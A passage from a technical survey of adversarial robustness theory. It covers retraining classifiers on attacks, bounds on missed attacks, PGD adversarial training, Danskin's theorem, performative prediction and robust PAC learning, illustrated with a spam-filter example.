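δ(p) = B·p_L + ½·(√(log² p − 8·B·p_L·log p) − log p).

The augmented loss L_N can use any loss that is never below the 0/1 loss, such as the hinge loss. The new part of the proof compares the real attacker's replies to the final classifier with those that the search returned:

1. If the search found the minimum of Q for an email, Lemma 4.1 implies that its reply gets through whenever the real attacker's does. The real attacker therefore causes no additional error on that email.
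2. If the search missed the minimum, the real attacker can cause at most one additional error. This step needs the 0/1 loss, because under the hinge loss a single missed attack could raise the risk by any amount.
3. The number of additional errors is therefore at most the number of misses, X, which has a mean of B·p_L. For independent misses, the Chernoff bound gives P(X ≥ B·p_L + t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2·B·p_L + t)). Setting the right-hand side equal to p and solving for t gives the second part of δ(p).

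With 100 malicious emails, p = 0.05 and p_L = 0.01, δ(p) is about 5.4 errors. The expected number of misses accounts for 1 of these, and the other 4.4 are a safety margin. If p_L rises to 0.1, δ(p) rises to 19.4. The margin matters less in large datasets. With 10,000 malicious emails and p_L = 0.01, δ(p) is 126, or 1.3% of the emails, compared with 5.4% with 100 emails.

δ(p) is about 3.0 even at p_L = 0, where the search never misses and so cannot cause additional errors. The Chernoff bound is convenient but imprecise for such small numbers. The exact binomial distribution gives a limit of zero misses at p_L = 0 and three at p_L = 0.01. Li and colleagues describe the relaxed bound as "tight in practice", which overstates its tightness for a small dataset.

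### Where the proof is weak

Both printed versions of the proof contain a slip in the first line. It starts from the lowest risk against the approximate oracle, but the proposition concerns the exact oracle. Substituting the exact oracle fixes the line, because the final classifier's risk cannot be below the lowest possible risk. The later steps stay the same.

The independence assumption is a more serious weakness, because some filters are harder to search than others, which makes misses cluster. Choosing separate random starting points for each email makes the searches independent only for a given filter. Suppose the search misses attacks on ten of the 100 emails for one filter in ten, and on none for the other nine. The average miss rate is 0.01, but the number of misses exceeds 5.4 with probability 10%, twice what the proposition allows. Without independence, Markov's inequality still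 guarantees fewer than B·p_L/p misses with probability at least 1 − p, but here that limit is 20 rather than 5.4.

Measuring p_L is also difficult because it requires knowing the best attack, and nobody can check all 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible emails in a vocabulary of 2,000 words. A defender can compare the search with a longer one, but if both searches miss the same attack, the estimate of p_L is too low. The exact solver of Kantchelian and colleagues would avoid this problem for tree ensembles, but it was too slow on retrained ensembles.

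Even a correct average miss rate for the search may be too low for the final classifier, because RAD stops when the search finds nothing new, even if the search missed an attack. Suppose that only one email is still open to new attacks, that the search finds one 90% of the time, and that closing every gap would take ten more successful searches. The loop then stops too early with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, although each search has only a 10% chance of missing.

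This is much less likely when several emails are open to new attacks, because the search has to miss all of them in the same round. If misses were independent and p_L were at most 0.01 for every email and every filter, the probability that a loop of up to 20 rounds ends with two or more such emails would be at most 20 × 0.01², or 0.2%. That is far better than the proposition's 5.4 errors, but it requires a limit on p_L that holds for every filter the loop produces, and a limit on the average is not enough.

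Retraining itself may raise p_L. It changes the classifier until one particular search fails, either by removing the attacks or by making them harder for that search to find. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines an extreme case in image classifiers trained against the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. In one pass through the training data, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network still resisted the one-step attack.

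Pan also saved the network every 100 batches to examine the collapse more closely. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under the ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. By then, the training attack's direction had become unrelated to that of the stronger attack. The training loss was nearly the same for the robust and collapsed networks, so training did not push the network back toward robustness.

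These networks trained only on freshly generated attacks, whereas RAD keeps the old ones, so RAD need not collapse in the same way. But if it did, its stopping rule would not detect the collapse, because the rule relies on the same search as the training. Pan's remedy tests the network after each pass with a second, stronger attack on separate images. If robustness has dropped too far, it resets the weights to a running average of earlier ones. This prevented the collapse in every run of a modified training method that otherwise collapsed in half its runs on one dataset. It did not work for plain one-step training, where the averaged weights deteriorated too.

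### Guarantees against a fixed attacker

A weak attacker can still support a weaker guarantee. Montasser and colleagues define the error of a classifier h against a particular attacker A as

err_A(h) = Pr[h(A(h, (x, y))) ≠ y].

The error of a classifier h under an attack A is the probability that h mislabels a new example after A has attacked it. Robust risk is at least as high, because it counts every example that has a misclassified variant, whether or not A can find it.

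Their 2021 algorithm works like CycleRobust, but it makes only one pass through the training examples and uses A instead of a perfect attack oracle. It stops when one classifier has withstood log(lit(H)/δ)/ε attacks in a row, where lit(H) is again the Littlestone dimension. A classifier whose error exceeds ε survives k attacks with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵏ. The learner produces at most lit(H) + 1 classifiers, so the probability that any classifier with error above ε survives that long is about δ.

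For the trusted-word filter, a classifier has to withstand 212 attacks in a row to bring the error against A down to 5% with 95% probability. In the worst case, the algorithm needs about 424,000 attacks to find such a classifier.

Theorem 12 in the paper assumes only that some classifier in the class has zero error against A, but the proof makes the stronger assumption that the data are robustly realizable. The argument needs this assumption because a weak attacker may fail to fool the best classifier directly, yet attack another classifier with an input that would fool both. The learner then receives an example that contradicts the best classifier, and the limit on the learner's mistakes no longer applies.

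The attacker may use randomness, but it must not learn or change over time. The result also does not cover stronger attackers, so it does not rule out a case like Pan's collapsed network, which would have a low error against the one-step attack. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether similar guarantees are possible for attackers that adapt, or for a whole family of attack methods.

### A limit on successful live attacks

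A defender who can keep updating the classifier after release gets a guarantee against every attacker, including those that adapt. In this model, the attacker knows the current classifier and submits altered versions of fresh examples. After each prediction, the defender learns the true label and can update the classifier. Theorem 8 in the 2021 paper states that, for robustly realizable data, the number of successful attacks is at most the online learner's mistake bound, which is lit(H) for an optimal learner.

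The proof uses the same counting argument as for CycleRobust, with successful attacks in place of the oracle's counterexamples. The defender does not need to know the perturbation set or have a way to search for attacks.

At most 2,000 attacks can ever succeed against the trusted-word filter, but they may be spread over many years. A weak search before release can lower the limit on successful attacks after release if the defender keeps using the same learner, because the mistake bound covers both periods. If the search finds 1,500 counterexamples, at most 500 attacks can succeed after release.

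The guarantee requires the defender to see each successful attack and its true label, which is hard to achieve in practice. Someone who falls for a fraudulent email may never report it, and the attacker can then send it again. If 1,000 emails arrive between updates, each mistake the learner could make may allow up to 1,000 successful attacks, which raises the limit for the trusted-word filter to two million. False reports can also invalidate the guarantee, because the resulting labels may not fit any classifier in the class. Montasser and colleagues suggest the model for systems whose operators can detect attacks in hindsight and update the classifier quickly, for instance because it runs on their own servers.

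Some successful attacks are provably unavoidable. The lower limit on their number is the same as for oracle calls, so for the trusted-word filter it is six, far below 2,000.

### Defences that looked robust

Weak attack searches have repeatedly made defences seem stronger than they were. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine uncertified defences for image classifiers, all accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. Seven defences made the gradient useless or misleading, so these attacks failed even though misclassified variants still existed.

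New attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the other. Some of the papers had combined their defence with adversarial training. Without it, six of the defences had accuracy of 9% or less under attack. A network that relied on adversarial training against a multi-step attack kept 47% accuracy and showed no sign of a hidden gradient.

Athalye and colleagues also list checks for whether a search is failing. A multi-step attack should do at least as well as a single-step one, and an attack with access to the classifier's internals at least as well as one without. An attack that can change the input without limit should always succeed. A defender can run the same checks on the oracle in a retraining loop. A failed check is strong evidence that the oracle misses attacks, but passing every check does not prove that it finds them all.

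Researchers continued to break published defences after 2018. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes an evaluation that broke all thirteen defences it tested, which dated from 2018 to 2020. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that researchers have bypassed over 50 published defences. Adversarial training remains one of the few methods to have withstood such tests, though it generalises poorly to other kinds of attack.

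### Testing robustness in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now commonly test image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it is the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark. A fixed set makes results comparable and prevents researchers from choosing a weak attack. But a new defence may have a weakness that none of the four attacks exploits. The checklist cited in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) therefore also calls for adaptive attacks, designed for the particular defence, and for checks that each search has run long enough.

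An attack's implementation can matter as much as the choice of attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks 102 attacks on nine neural networks and scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result that any of them achieved. One well-known attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. A defender using the second version could easily mistake a weak classifier for a robust one. The benchmark has the same limitation as estimates of p_L, because an attack with a perfect score can still miss variants that all the other attacks missed.

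Even with a good search, an average success rate can hide inputs that are much easier to attack. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, deliberately mislabelled 1% of the training images, choosing ones that seemed close to the decision boundary. They trained the network adversarially, then tested whether small changes to these images could make it predict the original labels. The changes succeeded for 91.10% of the images whose false labels the network had learned, whereas ordinary attacks of the same size succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images. The false labels probably made these images unusually easy to attack, so the higher figure does not apply to ordinary inputs, but it shows how far the worst cases can be from the average.

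Adaptive testing takes a lot of expert work, which AI agents may eventually reduce. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), one agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. These results are from March 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

A defender who uses RAD can likewise reserve a strong attack search for testing. If that search finds new attacks on the final classifier, the defender can add them to the data and continue the loop, but then needs a different search for the next test. If it finds none, the evidence for robustness is stronger but still not proof. Jung and Szyller point out that a single counterexample refutes a certificate but not a measured robust accuracy, which already allows for some failures.

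## Retraining on the latest attacks only

RAD's bound depends on keeping every attack, but many other methods train only on attacks against the current classifier and then discard them. This keeps the dataset small, but retraining on new attacks can make the classifier vulnerable to earlier ones again.

### A cycle with two features

Suppose a filter can look for two words, "free" and "pills". A legitimate email contains neither, so its feature vector is (0, 0). A spam email contains both, so its vector is (1, 1), and the spammer can remove one word. The hypothesis class has only two filters, one that blocks every email with "free" and one that blocks every email with "pills".

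The defender starts with the "free" filter. The spammer removes "free" and sends (0, 1). If the defender replaces the old spam example with this one, only the "pills" filter fits the data. The spammer then removes "pills" instead and sends (1, 0), and the defender goes back to the "free" filter. The two filters alternate forever, and every attack succeeds. Keeping the original spam email in the data changes nothing, because both filters block it.

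A defender who keeps all the attacks has the spam examples (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0) after two rounds. If the class also contains a filter that blocks any email with either word, training selects it and the spammer can no longer get through. Without that filter, RAD still stops because the next attack is already in the data, but that attack succeeds.

With only the two original filters, the defender can do better by choosing between them with equal probability for each email. The filter then catches half the spam, whichever word the spammer removes. No other mix does better, because the spammer would remove the word that the defender checks more often. This works only if the spammer can't predict the choice, and a spammer who can resend a blocked email needs only two attempts on average to get it through.

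The random choices, unlike either filter on its own, are part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that, under a technical assumption, approximate equilibria exist whenever both the classifier and the attacker can randomize.

### A robust equilibrium that retraining misses

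Retraining can also cycle when the class does contain a robust classifier. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear classifiers. In the paper's game, the label y is +1 or −1, and the features are independent given the label, with mean y·μᵢ for feature i. The attacker can shift every feature of every input, benign or malicious, by up to ε. The defender minimizes the expected hinge loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² on the weights w.

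A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, which means that the attacker can move its mean to zero or past it. For a linear classifier, the worst attack shifts each feature by −y·ε·sgn(wᵢ).

When μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the feature has a mean of 0.01 for malicious inputs, so ordinary training gives it a positive weight. The attacker lowers the mean to −0.01, and retraining on the altered data makes the weight negative. The attacker then raises the feature instead, which brings the mean to 0.03. Retraining makes the weight positive again because the feature is now more predictive than it was before any attack.

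Balcan and colleagues proved that a positive weight on a non-robust feature always becomes zero or negative in the next round, and that a negative weight becomes zero or positive. The weights could still converge if they shrank towards zero. To rule this out, they considered data with one robust feature and many weakly informative ones, each with ε > 2μᵢ and bounded variance. With enough of these weak features and a large enough λ, a substantial share of the weight stays on them in every round, so the classifier never converges.

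Yet the game has an equilibrium, and its classifier is unique. The attacker shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its mean, so the feature has a mean of zero for both classes and the classifier gives it no weight. The attacker can't gain from a different shift, because a feature with no weight doesn't affect the score.

Alternating best responses can leave this equilibrium even if they start there. When the weight is zero, the worst-attack formula gives a shift of sgn(0) = 0. The next training set contains the unaltered feature, with its mean of 0.01, so training can give it a nonzero weight again.

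The remedy is to put the attack formula into the training loss, which becomes

E[max(0, 1 − y·(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The defender now takes into account how the attack changes with w, as SMA does, instead of treating the last attack as fixed. Balcan and colleagues proved that the resulting classifier gives no weight to non-robust features. They could do this because linear classifiers have a formula for the worst attack, which neural networks lack.

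On artificial data with about 2,000 weak features and one robust feature that was right 70% of the time, alternating training reached 100% accuracy on unaltered inputs and 0% under attack. The formula-based method reached 70% on both. On the task of telling handwritten 0s from 1s, with attacks that could change each pixel by up to 64/255, alternating training had around 20% accuracy under attack after ten rounds, and the formula-based method had around 80%.

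Each round on the digits had five gradient steps. With only one step, the two methods were about equally robust, but alternating training became less robust as the researchers added steps. Fitting the latest attacks more closely therefore reduced robustness, as the theory suggests, since the theory assumes that the defender fits them exactly.

### Multiplicative weights

A defender can also turn the cycle itself into a useful classifier. The algorithm of Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, needs a list of m possible attacks, each with a loss Lᵢ(h) between 0 and 1 for every classifier h. In each of T rounds, it does the following:

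1. Give attack i a weight proportional to exp(η·Σ Lᵢ(h)), where the sum runs over the classifiers from all earlier rounds. Attacks that have done more damage so far get more weight.
2. Train a classifier on the weighted mix of attacks, and store it.

At the end, the defender draws one of the T stored classifiers at random for each input. Training may be inexact, provided that the loss on each mix is at most α times the lowest possible. Let τ be the lowest worst-case loss of any single classifier in the class. With η = √(ln m/(2T)), the expected loss of the random classifier under any attack on the list is at most

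α·τ + √(2·ln m/T).

By a standard result about this weighting rule, the second term bounds the attacker's regret, which is the average damage of the best single attack in hindsight minus that of the mixes the algorithm used. The average damage of the mixes is at most α·τ, because a classifier with a loss of at most τ against every attack also has a loss of at most τ against any mix of them.

In the two-word example τ is 1, so the bound is useless. But the same proof works if we replace τ with the loss of the best random choice of classifiers, which is ½, because against any mix of attacks at least one of those classifiers does at least as well as their average. The algorithm uses each of the two filters once every two rounds, so after any even number of rounds the stored filters catch exactly half the spam. The alternation that made retraining fail does no harm here because the defender keeps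 the old filters.

The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of m. For an email with 266 trillion variants, a regret of 0.05 takes about 26,600 rounds. But this form of the algorithm also has to calculate the loss of every attack in every round, which is infeasible for a list that long. It suits short lists better. Chen and colleagues tested it on handwritten characters with a few known types of corruption, such as altered backgrounds and shrunken digits. It clearly beat both training for the average corruption and training for each one separately.

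Replacing the random choice with a single classifier from the original class is NP-hard in general, even if each training step is exact. But if the loss is convex in the score, the defender can average the scores of the stored classifiers and keep the same bound. For neural networks, averaging adds one layer on top of the stored networks.

Averaging can even turn the two single-word filters into the robust filter that the class lacked. Each filter gives a score of +1 to emails it blocks and −1 to the rest. The average score is 1 for an email with both words, 0 for one with a single word, and −1 for one with neither, so a threshold of −0.5 blocks every email with either word. The bound doesn't guarantee this result, since a score of 0 still has a hinge loss of 1.

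### Retraining on data that react

A defender who generates no attacks, but regularly retrains on whatever has just arrived, also trains on replies to the latest classifier only. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this process converges. Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data when the defender uses a model with parameters θ. Each round chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the expected loss on data from D(θₜ).

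A model is stable if it is the best one for the data that it brings about, so that retraining returns the same model. The convergence theorem makes three assumptions:

- Changing the parameters by a distance s moves the data distribution by at most ε·s. The measure is the average distance that the data points have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- The gradient of the loss changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or the data.
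- The loss is strongly convex with constant γ, so it curves upwards at least as much as (γ/2)‖θ‖² in every direction.

Under these assumptions, each round multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ. Moving the model by s moves the data by at most εs, which changes the gradient by at most εβs. Strong convexity then limits the best model's movement to εβs/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model and retraining converges to it. With a factor of ½, for instance, ten rounds reduce the distance to the stable model to less than 0.1% of its original size.

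Retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the three assumptions fails. Suppose the loss is y·θ with θ between −1 and 1, and the data react so that y = εθ. This loss is smooth and convex but has no curvature. If θ is positive, y is also positive, and retraining gives θ = −1. Then y is negative, and retraining gives θ = 1. The model keeps alternating between these two values, however weakly the data react. Perdomo and colleagues also constructed examples where retraining fails because the loss is not smooth or because ε ≥ γ/β. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also concludes that the guarantee requires all three assumptions.

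The theorem is a poor fit for many spam filters. The hinge loss is not smooth, and a spammer who wants only to get past the filter may switch from removing one word to removing another after a tiny change in the weights. The assumptions are easier to meet when people value the score itself and face a quadratic penalty for changing their features, as the loan applicants do in a simulation by Perdomo and colleagues. These applicants change their features in proportion to the weights.

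With a finite sample in each round, the theorem guarantees convergence only to within a small distance of the stable model. It also requires ε < γ/(2β) and a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features.

Keeping some older data can help here too. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) studies a related setting and shows that retraining on a combination of data from recent rounds multiplies the contraction factor by √3/2, or about 0.87. The proof guarantees this contraction only once every two rounds, so the main benefit is that retraining is certain to converge even when the data reacts somewhat more strongly to the model.

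*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining can converge to a stable model that is the worst one available. For example, let the loss be θ²/2 − zθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the data react so that z = 0.8θ. Here β and γ are both 1, and ε is 0.8. For a fixed z, the best model is θ = z, so retraining from θ = 1 gives 0.8, then 0.64, and converges to 0. But once the data react, the defender's loss is θ²/2 − 0.8θ² = −0.3θ². This loss rises with every round of retraining, from −0.3 to 0, its highest possible value.

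Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between a stable model and the best one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. In the example, this bound is 1.6 and the actual distance is 1, so the bound is too loose to help. It is useful when the data change only slightly in response to the model. In a game against spammers, the best model is the Stackelberg solution that SMA looks for. Retraining can miss it because each round does not account for how spammers will react to the new model.

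### Adversarial training by gradient descent

The usual method for neural networks comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They state the goal as a min-max problem:

minimize over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all allowed changes δ.

The inner maximum is the worst attack on one input, and the outer minimum is the network that has the lowest loss under such attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the worst attack. It starts from a random point near the original image, repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the image back into the allowed range whenever a step takes it outside. Training then updates the network with one gradient step on the altered images and discards them.

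This method is quite different from full retraining on the latest attacks because its single step changes the weights only slightly. The weights still reflect thousands of earlier steps against other attacks, which may be why the method usually avoids the cycle that Balcan and colleagues describe. Their linear classifiers also did well with one step per round.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the network had 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. A network of the same size trained against Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack had 95.1% accuracy under that attack and 0.0% under PGD. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 98.8% without an attack and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested.

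Network size also mattered. Some small networks that learned the ordinary task well gave every image the same label when Mądry and colleagues trained them against PGD.

### What Danskin's theorem allows

The method calculates the gradient as if the attack were fixed, although the worst attack changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this under certain conditions. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of g(θ, δ) over all allowed δ, where g is differentiable in θ with a continuous gradient. If exactly one attack δ* achieves the maximum, then

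∇φ(θ) = ∇g(θ, δ*), with δ* held fixed.

A small enough step against this gradient lowers the worst-case loss. If several attacks tie for the worst, a direction is certain to lower the worst-case loss only if it lowers the loss for all of them.

Mądry and colleagues stated a stronger corollary, that the gradient at any one of the worst attacks is enough to find a step that lowers the worst-case loss. They proved that a step along this gradient raises the loss, but assumed that the opposite step lowers it. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample that works for every step size.

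The problem appears in a small example with two classifier parameters, a and b, and two attacks, whose losses are 1 + 2a + b and 1 − a + b. At a = b = 0, both losses are 1. The gradient for the first attack is (2, 1), so a descent step with step size 0.1 gives a = −0.2 and b = −0.1. The first loss falls to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.1, which increases the worst-case loss. Lowering only b by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9.

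Combining the gradients of both attacks gives the better direction. One third of (2, 1) plus two thirds of (−1, 1) is (0, 1), which changes only b. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a method by Latorre and colleagues that looks for the best such combination among a finite set of attacks. On CIFAR-10, the method gained robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But ordinary PGD training did better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, which are both standard components, and the researchers say current theory cannot explain why.

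An inexact attack search causes the same problem even without a tie. If the example starts at a = −0.01 and b = 0, the losses are 0.98 and 1.01. The second attack is the only worst one, so Danskin's theorem applies to it. If the search returns the first attack, its loss is only 3% too low, but a step against its gradient, however small, raises the worst-case loss. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that, strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to PGD for this reason. People usually stop the search early rather than look for the best attack, according to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023).

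Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that PGD finds only local maxima of the loss. They argued that a training step still reduces the loss for the attack PGD found, and that many random restarts found attacks with very similar losses. They also saw the training loss under attack fall steadily. This is good evidence that the method works on their data, but they also used PGD to measure that loss.

ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so their gradients jump at zero. Networks that use them therefore break another condition of the theorem. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) still derives a convergence guarantee from a test of how close each attack is to a maximum, but it assumes that the gradients change smoothly and that random sampling adds only limited noise.

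### Proofs for neural networks

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) avoids Danskin's theorem by studying extremely wide networks. With enough neurons in each layer, training needs to move each weight only slightly, so the network's output is almost linear in the weights. If the loss is convex, the training problem is then nearly convex, even though the attack may change abruptly from step to step.

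This lets them treat the attacker as an opponent who picks a new loss function in every round. Gradient descent on convex losses does almost as well on average as any fixed choice of weights, whatever the opponent picks. Let W* be the most robust network within the permitted distance of the starting weights. Its loss under the attacks used in training cannot exceed its worst-case loss. So at some step, the trained network's loss under those attacks is at most the worst-case loss of W* plus a small ε.

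The theorem covers ReLU networks of any depth H and any attack method, if the allowed variants of inputs with different labels don't overlap. An explicit projection step limits how far the weights can move. The required width grows with H¹⁶/ε⁷. For two layers and a gap ε of 0.1, with all constants set to 1, this gives about 655 billion neurons per layer.

The guarantee covers only the attack used in training. The theorem also holds for an attack that leaves every input unchanged, in which case it concerns only ordinary accuracy. To show that the worst-case loss of W* is itself small, Gao and colleagues need a network width that is generally exponential in the number of input features.

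They also support the observation that robust networks need more capacity. A hypothesis class that can fit any n inputs robustly must have a VC dimension at least on the order of n times the number of features. When there is no attacker, some networks can fit any n inputs with a VC dimension on the order of only n·log n.

*Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) removes the projection step for ReLU networks and reduces the required width from exponential to polynomial. Like the earlier theorem, it bounds the training loss but does not prove that the attack search succeeds.

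Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, proved a result about the search itself. It applies to two-layer networks of any width in which only the first layer is trained. The units are leaky ReLUs, which pass on a fraction of each negative input instead of replacing it with zero. The proof relies on a strong assumption about the data, that a linear classifier can separate the two classes with a margin γ larger than the attack size ν. Mianjy and Arora point out that a neural network isn't needed to classify such data.

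They also changed the loss that the attacker maximizes from log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) to −log(1 + eᶻ), where z is the score multiplied by the true label. Both increase as z falls, so the best attack is the same. But when the network is confidently right, the first loss has a gradient near zero, while the second still has a gradient large enough to guide the search. In their experiments, this change made little difference to the trained network's performance.

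Their theorem guarantees few confident errors under attack, even on new inputs. For linear classifiers, it covers all errors and gives an explicit number of training steps, each using a fresh example. With inputs of length at most 1, a margin of 0.2 and an attack size of 0.1, about 6 million steps are enough to reduce the robust risk to 10% on average. If the attack size rises to 0.19, the number is about 725 million.

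In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied whether ordinary training, without any attacks, eventually makes a network robust, using a network with two ReLU neurons and two training points. From almost every initialization that already classifies both points correctly with a low enough loss, gradient descent eventually puts the decision boundary midway between them, as far from each as possible. But the boundary's distance from that position shrinks only like 1/ln t after t steps. If reaching a certain distance takes 1,000 steps, halving it takes about a million and halving it again takes about a trillion. Smorodinsky and colleagues consider it very unlikely that larger networks would converge faster, though they proved the slow rate only for the small one.

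Recent theory has also moved away from extremely wide networks. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, cite earlier work showing that the almost linear regime is not enough to explain robustness. They analyse a two-layer network whose neurons cube their positive inputs. It is trained on artificial images, each with one patch containing a useful feature and several patches of random noise. As in a 2025 analysis by Li and Li, the training attacks can alter only the useful patch. A few images have a feature that the network cannot represent.

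The network can fit confident training labels for these images only by memorizing the images' noise. Lee and Chung proved that the memorized noise eventually outweighs the robust feature, so the network becomes easier to attack on new inputs while its training loss keeps falling. Using uncertain labels from a second network for the same images prevents this.

Real data contains a similar group of images. Sixty networks of one common type were trained with six robust training methods, using ten random starts per method. When each network was most robust, all 60 still got the same 5,217 training images wrong. For a much larger type of network, the number was 1,559.

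## From training data to new inputs

Everything that Li and colleagues proved about RAD concerns the training data, but the owner of a filter wants a low robust risk on new emails,

R_U(h) = Pr[h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x)],

which is the probability that a new example (x, y) has at least one variant that the classifier h mislabels.

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) defines what a guarantee of this kind requires. A learner robustly PAC (probably approximately correct) learns a hypothesis class H if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size m that meets the following condition. Given m independent examples from any robustly realizable distribution, the learner must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier with robust risk at most ε. The sample size may depend on the class but not on the distribution. The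 agnostic version drops the assumption that some classifier in H has zero robust risk, and the learner only has to come within ε of the lowest robust risk in H.

A learner is proper if it always returns a classifier from H, and improper if it may return something else, such as a majority vote of several classifiers. Using a proper learner loses little in ordinary learning, but when there is an attacker, some choices of H can be learned only by an improper learner.

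### VC dimension and dual VC dimension

The VC dimension d of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for filters that block an email if it contains at least a certain number of suspicious words. A single email can get either label, but no such filter blocks an email with three suspicious words and passes one with seven. For linear filters with n features and a threshold, d is n + 1, so it is 4 for the three-word toy filter.

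The dual VC dimension d* reverses the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every possible combination of outputs occurs on some input. For the word-count filters it is also 1, because no email passes a filter with threshold 3 but is blocked by one with threshold 7.

The dual VC dimension can be much larger than the VC dimension. Take three filters and eight emails, one for each combination of decisions the filters can make. The dual VC dimension is 3, but the VC dimension is only 1, because labelling two emails in all four ways would take four filters. Similarly, 2^(d+1) − 1 filters can have a VC dimension of d and a dual VC dimension of 2^(d+1) − 1, the highest possible for that d. With d = 10, d* can be as high as 2,047.

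### When low robust training error is enough

A robust empirical risk minimizer (RERM) returns the classifier in H with the fewest training examples open to attack. This is enough if the robust training error of every classifier in the class is close to its robust risk. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, shows that the number of examples this takes is

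m = O((v + log(1/δ))/ε²).

Here v is the VC dimension of the class's robust losses. It is the size of the largest set of examples such that, for every subset, some classifier in the class is vulnerable to attack on exactly the examples in that subset.

If every input has at most k variants, v is at most on the order of d·log k. This is because m examples have at most mk variants in total, which a class with VC dimension d can label in at most (emk/d)^d ways. To be open to attack on every possible subset of the examples, the class needs at least 2ᵐ labelings. As m grows, 2ᵐ soon exceeds (emk/d)^d, which limits v. With d = 10 and the 266 trillion variants of the earlier example, v is at most 551, which is 55 times the ordinary VC dimension but still manageable.

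For linear filters the attacker can even have infinitely many variants to choose from. Suppose the attacker can move x by a distance of up to r. The worst attack then lowers y·(w·x + b) by r‖w‖, so the filter is safe on the example if

w·(yx) + b·y − r‖w‖ > 0.

The left-hand side is linear in the n + 1 numbers yx and y, with r‖w‖ as the threshold. A linear classifier with n + 1 features can therefore determine whether an example is open to attack, so v is at most n + 2. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal proved in 2018 that under attacks of this kind the dimension does not rise above n + 1. A defender who uses a linear filter against norm-bounded attacks therefore only has to minimize the robust training error.

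### A class that no proper learner can handle

Montasser and colleagues proved that this approach can fail completely for other classes, even with a VC dimension of 1. To make every proper learner that sees at most 100 examples fail, they use 300 spam emails whose perturbation sets do not overlap. The class contains one filter for every way to choose 100 of the 300 emails. Each filter lets through exactly one variant of each of its 100 chosen emails and blocks everything else, and no two filters let the same variant through.

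The VC dimension is only 1, because no two messages can get all four combinations of labels. That would require one filter that lets both messages through and another that lets only the first through, but the construction doesn't allow two filters to let the same message through.

Now suppose that new emails come from only 200 of the 300, each equally likely. One filter has all its flaws in the other 100, so its robust risk is zero. The learner sees at most 100 of the 200 emails and can avoid filters with flaws in those. At least 200 of the 300 emails remain unseen. At least half of these can appear later, but the data doesn't show which. If the 200 possible emails are chosen at random, the flaws of whichever filter the learner picks affect at least 50 of them on average, so the average robust risk is at least 25%.

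More data would help in this example, because the learner would eventually see all 200 emails. Montasser and colleagues therefore combined versions of the construction for every sample size into a single class that still has VC dimension 1. No sample size is enough for a proper learner of that class.

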